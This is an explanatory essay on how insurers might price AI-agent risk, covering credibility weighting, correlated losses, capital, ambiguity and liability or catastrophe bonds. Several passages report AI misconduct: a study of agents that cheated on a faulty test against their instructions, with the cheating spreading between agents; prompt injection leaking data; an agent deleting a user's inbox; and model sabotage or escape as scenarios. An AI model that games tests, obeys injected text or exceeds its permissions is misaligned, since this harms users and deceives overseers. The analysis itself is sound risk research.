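Suppose an insurer covers four uses of AI agents, has no reason to rank them, and has recorded ten claims in 620 deployment-years (all invented numbers). Without pooling, it would charge nothing for expected losses on the two uses with no claims. With complete pooling, it would charge every use for the overall rate of 1.61%. The Bühlmann-Straub estimates lie between these extremes. With k = 100:

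| Use | Deployment-years | Claims | Own rate | Z | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 400 | 8 | 2.00% | 0.80 | 1.85% |
| Invoice checking | 150 | 2 | 1.33% | 0.60 | 1.31% |
| Travel booking | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 0.84% |
| Stock ordering | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0.17 | 1.05% |

To get the estimates, the actuary first needs a common mean. This is the average of the four observed rates, weighted by Z:

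(0.80 × 2.00% + 0.60 × 1.33% + 0.33 × 0 + 0.17 × 0) ÷ (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.33 + 0.17) = 1.26%

The common mean, 1.26%, is lower than 1.61% because refunds have almost two-thirds of the exposure but are only one of the four uses. The estimate for refunds is 0.80 × 2.00% + 0.20 × 1.26% = 1.85%. Travel booking gets a lower estimate than stock ordering because it has gone longer without a claim. Multiplying each estimate by its exposure and adding the results gives ten claims, the number that occurred. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open actuarial textbook, explains that weighting the common mean by Z guarantees this balance.

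### Why the data cannot supply k

The value of 100 for k was an assumption. Since k is the variance due to chance divided by the variance of true loss rates between uses, an insurer would like to estimate it from the claims. The usual method, given in the textbook, is to measure how much the observed rates differ and subtract the differences that chance would produce.

The method fails on these four uses. The squared differences from the overall rate, weighted by exposure, add up to about 0.025. If claims are Poisson and all four uses are equally risky, chance alone would produce about 0.048 on average. The subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible. With so few claims, large differences between the uses could easily go unnoticed, so this result doesn't establish that they are equally risky and should all pay for 1.61%.

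More claims from the same four uses would help only up to a point, because four loss rates are a poor guide to how much AI uses differ in general. If true rates follow a bell curve, then even if the insurer knew all four exactly, the 95% range for their variance would span a factor of about 43, and so would the range for k. The insurer would need data on more uses to narrow these ranges further.

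Actuaries sometimes choose k by judgement, as the textbook acknowledges, so it is worth rerunning the example with other values:

| Use | k = 25 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 1.94% | 1.85% | 1.72% |
| Invoice checking | 1.29% | 1.31% | 1.45% |
| Travel booking | 0.35% | 0.84% | 1.35% |
| Stock ordering | 0.58% | 1.05% | 1.43% |
| Common mean | 1.04% | 1.26% | 1.49% |

The estimate for refunds barely changes, but the estimate for travel booking nearly quadruples. At an average payment of $240,000, the expected loss for travel booking rises from about $830 a year to about $3,240. The choice of k implies a belief about how much loss rates differ between uses. With k at 25, the standard deviation of true loss rates between uses is about twice their mean, and with k at 500 it is a little over a third of the mean. An underwriter can at least debate which spread is more plausible,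 and could base k on how much loss rates differ between types of professional work or software in established insurance lines, without adopting the loss rates themselves.

### Deployments, uses and models

AI risks also form a hierarchy. A retailer's refund agent is one of many, and refunds are one of many uses of the same model. William Jewell extended credibility theory to hierarchies in 1975, and Campo and Antonio apply his method to companies grouped into branches within industries.

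The insurer starts with an average for all models, then adjusts it for one model's record, for the record of one use of that model, and finally for the record of one deployment. A new deployment with no record gets the estimate for its use, and a new use gets the estimate for its model.

The weight for a use is the same Z as before. The weight for a model is

S ÷ (S + r)

where S is the sum of the Z values of the model's uses, and r is the variance between uses of one model divided by the variance between models. Suppose the four uses in the example all run on one model, the average for all models is 2%, and r is 1. S is 1.9, so the model's own mean of 1.26% gets a weight of 1.9 ÷ 2.9 = 0.66, and the estimate for the model is 1.52%. Stock ordering now gets 1.26% instead of 1.05%, because agents on other models have had more claims.

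S cannot exceed the number of uses. If a model has spent a million deployment-years on refunds and nothing else, S is at most 1. With r at 1, the insurer then gives that record a weight of at most one half when pricing a new use. This seems right, since the insurer learns mostly about refunds from a long record of refunds.

The variance between models is even harder to estimate than the variance between uses. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so an insurer has few providers to compare.

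### Who pays for the borrowing

In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein proved that pulling several estimates toward a common value reduces their total squared error, even if the quantities are unrelated. Ten years earlier, Herbert Robbins had written that one of the observations being combined could be on a butterfly in Ecuador and another on an oyster in Maryland. As the post on Gelman's blog explains, this is less mysterious than it seems, because unrelated quantities usually differ so much that the estimated variance between them is large. Z, the weight on each quantity's own data, is then close to 1, and the estimates barely move toward the common value.

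Pooling reduces the total error, but it can make individual estimates worse. Suppose an insurer covers 20 uses with 100 deployment-years each. Nineteen have a true loss rate of 1% and one has a true rate of 6%, but the insurer doesn't know which. The average is 1.25%. With k = 100, each estimate gives half its weight to the use's own record and half to the average. Compared with using each record alone, pooling cuts the total expected squared error by about half but raises the error for the dangerous use by about 19%. The estimate for that use averages 3.6%, so premiums based on it would cover only about 60% of the expected loss.

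Customers may know more than the insurer about what their agents do. If operators of the dangerous use realise that cover is cheap, they will buy more of it, and the insurer's average risk will rise. Statistical pooling works best when the price doesn't change the mix of customers. An insurer should therefore keep looking for facts that distinguish an unusual use from the others, such as a permission the other agents don't have, and move that use out of the exchangeable group when it finds such a fact.

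### Borrowing from older lines of insurance

An insurer with too few AI claims to pool can base its rates on other kinds of insurance. Claims Journal (2012) reported that some early cyber insurers based their rates on miscellaneous errors-and-omissions cover because there were so few cyber claims.

Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues examined more than 180 sets of filings with US state regulators from 2007 to 2017 in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*. One insurer took its loss trend from ten years of fiduciary claims, which typically concern the mismanagement of other people's money, such as pension funds. It is hard to see why those losses should follow the same trend as losses from hacking. Another insurer reported analysing its main competitors' rates, which the researchers translated as "We're using someone else's guess." If several insurers copy one another's prices, their agreement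 is no evidence that the prices are right.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses cyber claims to identify the components of a loss, software post-mortems to identify how systems fail, and AI incident databases to identify types of harm. It does not use any of them to estimate how often AI agents cause claims. Excluding such data from frequency estimates seems a good general rule, because the cost of a harm often depends little on whether a human or an AI agent caused it, while the frequency depends heavily on the agent.

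Professional indemnity (errors-and-omissions) insurance, which lawyers buy, is the closest match for AI agents that do professional work. Flo and Rudolf planned to have people assess legal work by humans and by AI. If the mistake rates were indistinguishable, they would use human lawyers' claims history to price the AI work. They argue that the size of a loss depends almost entirely on the case, and that whether a client sues depends only partly on the AI. Both points support using lawyers' past claims to estimate the size of losses from AI work.

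Frequency needs more care because AI works faster. Suppose human lawyers handle 100 matters a year and have one claim per 50 lawyer-years, or one per 5,000 matters. An AI system with the same error rate that handles 10,000 matters a year should produce two claims a year, but an insurer that treated it as one lawyer would expect 0.02. Matters are therefore a better unit of exposure than lawyers. The mix of errors may differ too, since Flo and Rudolf expect a larger share of AI claims to involve errors of substance. Identical copies of an AI model can also make the same mistake on the same day, which lawyers at different firms rarely do.

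Technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial losses that clients suffer from faulty software or services, already covers products that many customers use in identical copies. Its records can show what happens when one defect reaches many customers, and how contracts between vendors and clients limit damages. They are less useful for judging how an AI agent behaves, because engineers can often reproduce an ordinary software bug, while an agent may respond differently to the same input. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Reconstructing what the agent had done and why was not straightforward, which could make such claims slower and more expensive to settle. Leung and colleagues find that these policies often exclude or under-insure AI that a company builds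 for itself, so the records may also lack the data an AI insurer most needs.

For a leak of customer records, cyber insurance is the best source of loss data. The costs of investigating a breach, notifying customers and defending lawsuits should be similar whether an agent or a stolen password caused it. Cyber insurers also have experience with attackers who adapt to defences. But Zhu points out that cyber policies usually pay only after a security failure or something similar. If an agent sends the wrong refund with no attacker involved, the loss may never appear in cyber records. An insurer that borrows the cyber claim rate leaves out these mistakes.

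Product liability insurance has the best evidence on physical injury and on design defects that many identical products share. Because it covers bodily injury and property damage, its loss data are a poor guide to purely financial loss, and they suit a warehouse robot better than an AI agent that issues refunds. The data also come from products such as toasters, which stay the same after they are sold, whereas a vendor can change an AI product overnight.

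The timing of claims also differs. Product liability policies typically cover harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues years later. Many cyber policies instead cover liability claims made during the policy year. An actuary who combines one year of claims from each line without adjusting for this difference will undercount product liability claims filed in later years.

For most agents, it is sensible to combine data from several sources. The insurer of a retailer's refund agent could take the cost of a data leak from cyber claims and the cost of wrong refunds from the retailer's own books, then use tests to estimate how often each occurs. It should put a wide range around the result so that the agents' own claims outweigh it sooner.

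### What small losses reveal about large ones

Zhu divides AI losses into a catastrophe part and an attritional part, which consists of frequent, fairly small losses like those in technology errors-and-omissions insurance. Every method so far works much better for the attritional part. The rare large losses would be easier to price if insurers could also use the plentiful data on small ones.

A version of the Bühlmann-Straub model allows for this. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026), which deals with group life insurance, describes a model that estimates several kinds of claim together and includes the covariance between them. Suppose operators' rates of small and large losses vary by the same proportion, with a correlation of ρ. If the insurer has only the small-loss record to go on, its best linear estimate for one operator is

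large-loss rate = average large-loss rate × [1 + ρ × Z × (own small-loss rate ÷ average small-loss rate − 1)]

An operator with half the average number of small losses and a Z of 0.8 has an estimated rate of large losses 40% below average if ρ is 1 and 20% below average if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is zero, the small losses don't affect the estimate.

Even a perfect correlation only helps the insurer compare operators. The insurer still needs another source for the average large-loss rate. If that rate could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 a year, knowing that a careful operator should get a 40% discount does little to narrow the range of plausible prices.

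For some catastrophes, ρ may be close to zero because their causes differ from those of routine errors. Agents misread refund policies because they misunderstand text, whereas the theft of a frontier developer's model exploits weak security, and deliberate sabotage by a model has a different cause again. Ten million correctly handled refunds would therefore be very little evidence about the risk of theft or sabotage.

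Small losses could even become less common while large ones become more common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that AI agents have become more accurate and better aligned, but that their capabilities are growing faster than their reliability. It describes the worst incidents as becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. A more accurate agent makes fewer small mistakes, so its owner may give it more authority, which means each remaining mistake can do more damage. An insurer that extrapolated from the falling number of small claims would cut its price for covering large losses just as they became more likely.

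Many large losses share causes with small ones. Leung and colleagues discuss what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads material from untrusted sources and can communicate with the outside world. Prompt injection can make such an agent leak one customer's address or an entire database, depending on what it can reach. Excessive permissions and poor monitoring can also cause both small and large losses. A wrong refund costs little if a clerk notices it that afternoon, but may cost millions if the agent repeats it for a month.

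This reply is convincing for data leaks and runaway errors. It is much weaker for model theft or deliberate sabotage, where nobody has shown that ordinary mistakes have the same causes. Insurers could measure the overlap by recording the cause of every claim from the start, as Zhu recommends, and comparing causes across loss sizes. If excessive permissions account for 30% of losses under $100,000 and about 30% of those above $1 million, small losses with that cause are relevant to large ones. Small losses contain no information about a cause that appears only among the largest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would supply much of this evidence.

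Insurers could also check whether operators with many small losses later have more large ones, after allowing for how much they use AI. If the half of operators with the worse small-loss records had twice the large-loss rate of the other half, insurers would need about 50 large losses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They might collect 50 losses above $1 million within a few years, but they should not wait for 50 catastrophes to run the same test on those.

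To price catastrophe risk, insurers would have to rely mostly on near misses and experiments. Suppose operators remove unnecessary permissions from a random half of their agents. If small leaks and blocked attempts to copy whole databases both fall by half in that group, the two probably share a cause. If only the small leaks fall, the insurer has no reason to lower its price for large ones.

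## Correlated losses and the charge for not knowing

An insurer that knows exactly how often each policy will have a loss can still be ruined if too many of them have it in the same year. Suppose it sells 100 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss (the numbers are invented). It expects $10 million in claims a year, however the losses are connected. How far a typical year strays from that figure depends on ρ, the correlation between any two policies:

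standard deviation = s × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

N is the number of policies and s is the standard deviation for a single policy, about $1 million. If the losses are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the total loss is about $10 million. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to $33 million. If all the policies have losses together, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is $100 million, because the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year.

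A correlation of 0.1 is strong for rare losses. It means that when one policyholder has a loss, any other has a 10.9% chance of a loss in the same year, compared with 0.9% when the first has none.

Selling more policies reduces an insurer's relative risk much less when losses are correlated. Going from 100 independent policies to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation from 100% of expected claims to 10%. With a correlation of 0.1 between policies, it falls only from 329% to 315%. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* derives a similar floor on risk for a fault that hits every policy at once, and concludes that insurers then need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or a public backstop as well as accurate prices.

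### What connects AI losses

The most obvious connection between deployments is that most rely on models from the same three providers, and a provider can change a model for all its customers at once. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later because many users found the model sycophantic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives this example and others that don't involve the model itself. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce tool. Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A single court ruling can also increase the liability of thousands of deployers.

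The same report mentions some protections. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, most application developers keep a backup with another provider, and frequent rebuilding removes old flaws. A backup helps most in an outage and much less when the main model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

Leung and colleagues contrast a model failure with a hurricane, which has an external trigger and a measurable intensity. A property insurer can also limit its hurricane losses by counting the houses it covers on each stretch of coast. To do the same for AI, an insurer would need to know which models, tools and cloud services each policyholder depends on, and according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, nobody tracks this systematically.

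Spreading policies across vendors may not reduce the correlation between losses, because two vendors can run on the same underlying model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out. The paper is about insurers' own use of AI, which also links insurers to one another because several could misprice the same risk at the same time.

Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one test set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so losses could become rarer and more correlated as models improve. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Those figures exaggerate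 how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes were the same for all three. For example, forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models and measured how different any two were by how little one's text helped to compress the other's. They corrected agreement on wrong answers for chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is the maximum. It fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different. If choosing dissimilar models also halved the correlation between insured losses, from 0.1 to 0.05, the standard deviation in the example would fall from $33 million to $24 million. That reduction would be useful, but wrong answers in a test are only a rough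 guide to losses.

### Failures that spread from agent to agent

AI agents can also copy one another's behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model, and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Over five rounds, each agent could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% at the end where they posted warnings.

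Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In a smaller experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Yet of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the shared record, 59 still cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

The same model cheated 7% of the time when working alone and 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, so testing agents one at a time gives an insurer weaker evidence. Suppose each failure triggers R more failures on average, where R is below 1. In a simple model of contagion, this multiplies expected claims by 1 ÷ (1 − R). The standard deviation is also 1 ÷ (1 − R) times that of independent policies with the same expected claims. If R is 0.5, expected claims double, and the standard deviation is twice that of independent policies with the same doubled claims.

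Nobody has measured R for insured losses, and Vaid's 44% can't be used as a correlation in the formula above, because cheating on a programming test may cause no financial loss and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The cheating also didn't persist in the networks, since all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so mixing models might slow the spread. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the brand alone doesn't justify a discount.

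### From correlation to capital

Correlation raises the price because the insurer needs more capital for bad years. Insurers commonly set the premium so that the chance of exhausting their reserves stays below a chosen level, a rule that actuaries described to Hogarth and Kunreuther (*Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, 1992). European regulation uses a 1-in-200 chance per year.

For the 100 policies, the capital needed is roughly the claims in a 1-in-200 year minus the $10 million of expected claims. If investors want 8% a year for putting that capital at risk (an assumed figure), the price before expenses is:

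| How the policies fail | Claims in a 1-in-200 year | Capital | Yearly cost of capital | Price per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $40 million | $30 million | $2.4 million | $124,000 |
| Correlation of 0.1 | $220 million | $210 million | $16.8 million | $268,000 |
| All together | $1 billion | $990 million | $79.2 million | $892,000 |

Each policy has an expected loss of $100,000 in every row. The rest of the price, which pays for capital, rises from $24,000 to $792,000.

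The middle row assumes that all the policies share a loss rate that varies from year to year. A correlation of 0.1 can also arise in a way that this capital rule misses. Suppose each policy has an independent 0.9% chance of an ordinary loss each year, and there is also a 0.1% chance of a fault that hits all 100 policies. Each policy still has about a 1% chance of a loss, and the standard deviation is still $33 million. But the 1-in-200 figure is only $40 million, the same as for independent policies, because the fault occurs on average once in 1,000 years. The insurer would hold no extra capital for a possible $1 billion loss.

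*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* bases part of the premium on the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, and an average like this does reflect a shared fault. In the worst 0.5% of years, claims average about $240 million with the shared fault and $48 million if all losses are independent. For AI, where the worst case may be one model failing everywhere, an average over the worst years seems a better basis for the loading than a single cutoff.

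### Uncertainty about the rate

So far the insurer has known that the loss rate is 1%. Suppose instead that one expert puts it at 0.2% and another at 1.8%, and the insurer thinks each is equally likely to be right. Expected claims on 100 policies are still $10 million, but the insurer is now uncertain about the loss rate itself as well as about how many losses will occur at a given rate.

With 100 policies, chance produces a standard deviation of 99% of expected claims, and disagreement about the rate produces a separate one of 80%. With 10,000 policies, the first falls to 10% but the second stays at 80%, because every policy has the same unknown rate. This is why, in the earlier example, selling more underpriced flood policies made the insurer more likely to lose money.

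Uncertainty about the rate, unlike a shared fault, can shrink quickly once claims arrive. An insurer with 10,000 policies would expect 20 claims in the first year if one expert is right and 180 if the other is, so it would know which to believe by the first renewal. It should then remove most of the charge for this uncertainty. An insurer covering ten frontier developers would expect 0.02 claims or 0.18, so it would have to keep the charge for much longer.

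An insurer can allow for the disagreement by holding enough capital for the worse estimate. If it wants to survive a 1-in-200 year even at a rate of 1.8%, it has to plan for $60 million of claims on its 100 policies instead of $40 million. *Ambiguity and insurance* gives a general theory of this approach, in which an insurer maximises profit while keeping its chance of ruin acceptable across a range of estimates. Under fairly general conditions, a more ambiguous portfolio needs at least as much capital as a less ambiguous one.

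### How much actuaries charge for ambiguity

Researchers call a probability ambiguous when data are scarce or experts disagree about it. In a mail survey of North American actuaries, Hogarth and Kunreuther tested how ambiguity affects prices. They asked each actuary to price a computer maker's warranty on a component that cost $100 to repair, and about 460 gave usable prices. They varied the chance of a breakdown (0.1%, 1% or 10%), the number of computers, whether experts agreed on the probability, and whether breakdowns were independent or a flaw would make every component fail. The ambiguous versions still included a best estimate of the probability, so ambiguity did not change the expected loss.

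The table shows the average share of the quoted price that the expected loss made up. A lower share means a larger loading.

| | Experts agree on the probability | Experts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent breakdowns | 85% | 56% |
| All components fail together | 60% | 36% |

Ambiguity and correlation each raised the price by a similar amount, and together they raised it much more. Six actuaries refused to insure at all, and five of them had been given the version with both.

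The bottom row contradicts expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk. If all the components fail together, the insurer faces a single gamble. Under the theory, a 1% chance averaged from several opinions should then be worth the same as a 1% chance that everyone accepts. The actuaries' notes suggest that they started from the expected loss and added a margin by judgement. One actuary, who priced a 10-cent expected loss at 12 cents, wrote "want 20% hedge".

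Insurers have reasonable grounds for such a margin. When several insurers estimate an ambiguous risk, the one with the lowest estimate tends to offer the lowest price and win the business, so an insurer should suspect that the policies it wins are underpriced. An insurer's managers also have more to lose from its failure than shareholders with diversified investments do.

Disagreement among experts can greatly raise the price of insuring correlated losses. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports what actuaries would charge to insure 100,000 computers that would all fail together, when the best estimate of the probability of failure was 1%. The median price was about $1.22 per computer when experts agreed and $11 when they didn't, as if the probability were 11%. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the ninefold difference is rough.

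Underwriters, who decide what to charge customers, showed the same pattern in a separate survey with 171 completed questionnaires from 43 companies. To cover a leaking underground storage tank with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, they charged an average of about $17,500, against an expected loss of $10,000. They charged $27,000 if experts disagreed about the probability, $24,400 if the loss could be anything from zero to $2 million, and $32,300 if both were true. Only 9% of the reinsurers approached gave valid answers, but they also charged twice as much to cover a defective product when both the probability and the loss were uncertain.

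If an actuary, an underwriter and a reinsurer each add a margin for the same uncertainty, the customer pays for it several times. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters disclose their adjustments so that someone can spot the duplication. In follow-up interviews, reinsurers said they would usually cover a risk that experts disagreed about, at a higher price, but would tend to decline at any price if the buyer might know something important that they didn't. They could easily decline a frontier developer that keeps its worst test results private for this reason.

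A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 US insurance professionals to price a $100,000 loss from flood, hurricane or fire. Premiums averaged 25% more when two advisers both gave a range of 0.5% to 2% than when both said 1%, and 30% more when one said 0.5% and the other 2%. But the average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who simply priced at that average would also charge 25% more. The researchers tried to correct for this, but their correction is too small because the accepted manuscript puts the average expected loss at $1,125 instead of $1,250. Much of the increase may therefore come from averaging and not from a charge for ambiguity.

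These prices are all hypothetical, so no competitor could undercut them. They support a sizeable charge for ambiguity when losses are also correlated, but an AI insurer could not safely copy a multiplier from them.

### What 6% of the limit means

Insurers often compare prices as a share of the policy limit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives typical ranges for two established lines of insurance and a range for catastrophe cover for frontier AI developers. The dollar amounts are for a $100 million limit.

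| Cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $300,000 to $3 million |
| Catastrophic frontier AI losses | about 6% to 10% | $6 million to $10 million |

The frontier range comes from Trout's conversations with insurers about what they might charge if the law required such cover, so it isn't based on policies anyone has sold. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC, which did not fund the article.

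Trout expects a few insurers to offer limits of up to a few hundred million dollars at these prices, and supply to fail much above $500 million. A higher premium might not fix that, because Hogarth and Kunreuther found that insurers first ask whether they could bear the largest possible loss alongside everything else they cover, and set a price only if they could. An insurer that covered ten developers for $500 million each could lose $5 billion if one cause affected them all. Anthropic's warning to investors about limited insurance capacity is consistent with this. For now, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, insurers manage accumulation by excluding events such as large outages at model providers and by keeping limits in the tens of millions.

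A price of 6% of the limit does not mean that insurers see a 6% chance of a catastrophe. Two insurers could both charge $6 million for a $100 million limit while holding very different views of the danger. In this invented example, every loss uses the full limit and capital again costs 8% a year:

| Part of the premium | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss | 1% | 3% |
| Expected loss | $1 million | $3 million |
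| Expenses | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Capital held for the policy | $40 million | $15 million |
| Cost of that capital | $3.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Charge for uncertainty | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| **Premium** | **$6 million** | **$6 million** |

Insurer B thinks a loss is three times as likely, but it needs less capital for this policy because it has more unrelated business to spread the risk across. Anyone estimating the probability of a loss from the premium, as researchers have done for nuclear insurance, therefore needs to know how much capital the insurer holds and what that capital costs.

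The chance of a claim could also be higher than 6%. If the average claim used only a tenth of the limit, Insurer A's expected loss of $1 million would imply a 10% chance of a claim each year.

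## Liability bonds, catastrophe bonds and compulsory cover

When insurers will not quote, or quote a price that no developer will pay, the public bears the risk of a large AI accident. Under several proposals, someone else would put up money to cover the losses, or the developer would set it aside before an accident.

Suppose a developer's AI system causes $100 million of harm to strangers. Under a liability policy, an insurer pays and bears the loss. Under a surety bond, a guarantor pays the victims and loses money only if the developer can't repay it. Under a cash assurance bond, the developer forfeits $100 million it has already deposited with a regulator or trustee. Under a catastrophe bond, investors put up the money in advance and lose it if the event fits the contract's definition.

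| Instrument | Who bears the loss | What determines its size | What determines its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | The insurer, up to the limit | The limit that the buyer or the law chooses | How often losses happen and how large they are |
| Surety bond | The developer, or the guarantor if the developer can't repay | The cost of the obligation it guarantees | The chance of a loss that the developer can't repay |
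| Cash assurance bond | The developer | The harm in a chosen scenario | What the developer could have earned on the money |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | How much investors will commit | The chance that the trigger is met, and investors' required return |

The guarantor's risk is low only while the harm is small compared with the developer's assets. If a harmful event has a 2% chance a year and the developer would be unable to repay one time in ten, the guarantor expects to lose 0.2% of the bond each year. If the event would bankrupt the developer and leave nothing to recover, the expected loss is the full 2%. A surety bond for a catastrophe therefore works like insurance, and the guarantor needs the same probability estimate that insurers lack.

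### Sizing a deposit from a scenario

Nobody needs that probability to size a cash deposit. A regulator can ask what a bad accident would cost and demand that amount.

The economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed assurance bonds for environmental damage in *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990). A firm planning something with uncertain effects would deposit money equal to the best current estimate of the largest damage it might do, and the deposit would earn interest in an escrow account. The firm would get its money back as it showed that the damage had not happened or would be smaller than estimated. Otherwise the money would pay for repairs and compensation. Because the firm bears the burden of proof, it has a reason to pay for research that could release its deposit. That would suit AI, where developers know much more about their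 systems than regulators or insurers do.

Liability bonds work best when the maximum possible loss is known. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes holding an AI agent's fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. If the task involves moving a client's money, the agent's provider also posts collateral before the client releases the funds, much as a building contractor supplies a performance bond. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) tested a similar bond on software agents working with a database and found that it substantially reduced uncompensated harm. The paper covers only limited losses from authorized actions and leaves insurer guarantees for later work. A retailer could use such a bond for a refund agent that can pay out at most $500 at a time, but it would be little help if the whole customer database leaked.

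Mining has the longest record with deposits and guarantees of this kind. Before coal companies dig, US law requires them to guarantee the cost of restoring the land. Many states let large companies "self-bond", which means their promise to pay is backed only by their own finances. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), three of the country's largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in self-bonds. The companies largely replaced those promises with outside guarantees as they came out of bankruptcy, so the public did not have to pay the $2 billion. The office still suggested that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds, because they are worth least when a company fails.

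Real bonds can also be far too small. At the Summitville gold mine in Colorado, whose owner went bankrupt in 1992, the state held a bond of less than $10 million, but the public clean-up cost more than $150 million. Restoring a mine is more predictable than cleaning up after an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, so an AI regulator should expect errors in sizing bonds to be at least as large.

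### The price inside a bond

A deposit costs the developer money even if it avoids the need to price the risk. Suppose a developer has to put $1 billion in an escrow account that earns 4% a year, when it could have earned 15% by investing the money in its own business (both rates are invented). The deposit then costs it $110 million a year, or 11% of the amount covered. That is slightly more than the 6% to 10% of the limit that insurers have suggested for frontier cover, and the developer still bears the loss if an accident happens.

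The refund rule matters just as much. At $110 million a year, a deposit costs $220 million if the regulator returns it after two years and $1.1 billion if it returns it after ten. For a mine, inspectors can return the money once the land has recovered. It is less clear when a released AI model has become safe, particularly if anyone can download it and the developer can't recall it. A regulator that returns half the deposit after two years without an incident is treating those years as good evidence of safety, but they are very weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes.

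The choice of scenario also depends on an unstated judgement about probability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the AIUC coalition, warned of a severe AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses, which Insurance Business notes is a scenario and not a forecast. A $100 billion deposit would take most of the $131 billion that Anthropic has on hand, and would exclude smaller developers. A regulator that required only $1 billion would be implicitly treating the larger event as too unlikely to plan for, which might be right.

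One advantage of a deposit over insurance is that the developer loses its own money in an accident, so the deposit doesn't create moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk because someone else will pay.

### A catastrophe bond for AI developers

Developers could avoid tying up their own cash by paying investors to supply it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets, and pay the investors a yearly coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the entity would release some or all of the money to fund payouts.

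The proposal assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. To compensate them for uncertainty, it adds four to six times that amount, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Existing catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly two to five. The coupon scales with the assumed loss, so an expected loss of 4% would give 20% to 28% at the same multiples.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. That is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. According to AI Frontiers, this amount of cover is a floor, and the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by regulation and investors' growing confidence.

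The bond also needs a trigger, the event that releases the money. A trigger based on court-awarded damages would be accurate but could leave victims waiting for years. A parametric trigger, based on something measurable such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a set threshold, would release the money quickly, but the payout might not match the harm. AI Frontiers also considers a trigger based on total AI losses across the industry. It suggests combining triggers, so that a technical event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who is liable.

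When catastrophes are rare, the mismatch between a bond's trigger and actual harm can be severe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the bond's trigger is met in 60% of years with a catastrophe and 1% of years without one. The bond then pays out in about 1.6% of years, but only about 38% of those payouts follow a catastrophe, and 40% of catastrophes bring no payout.

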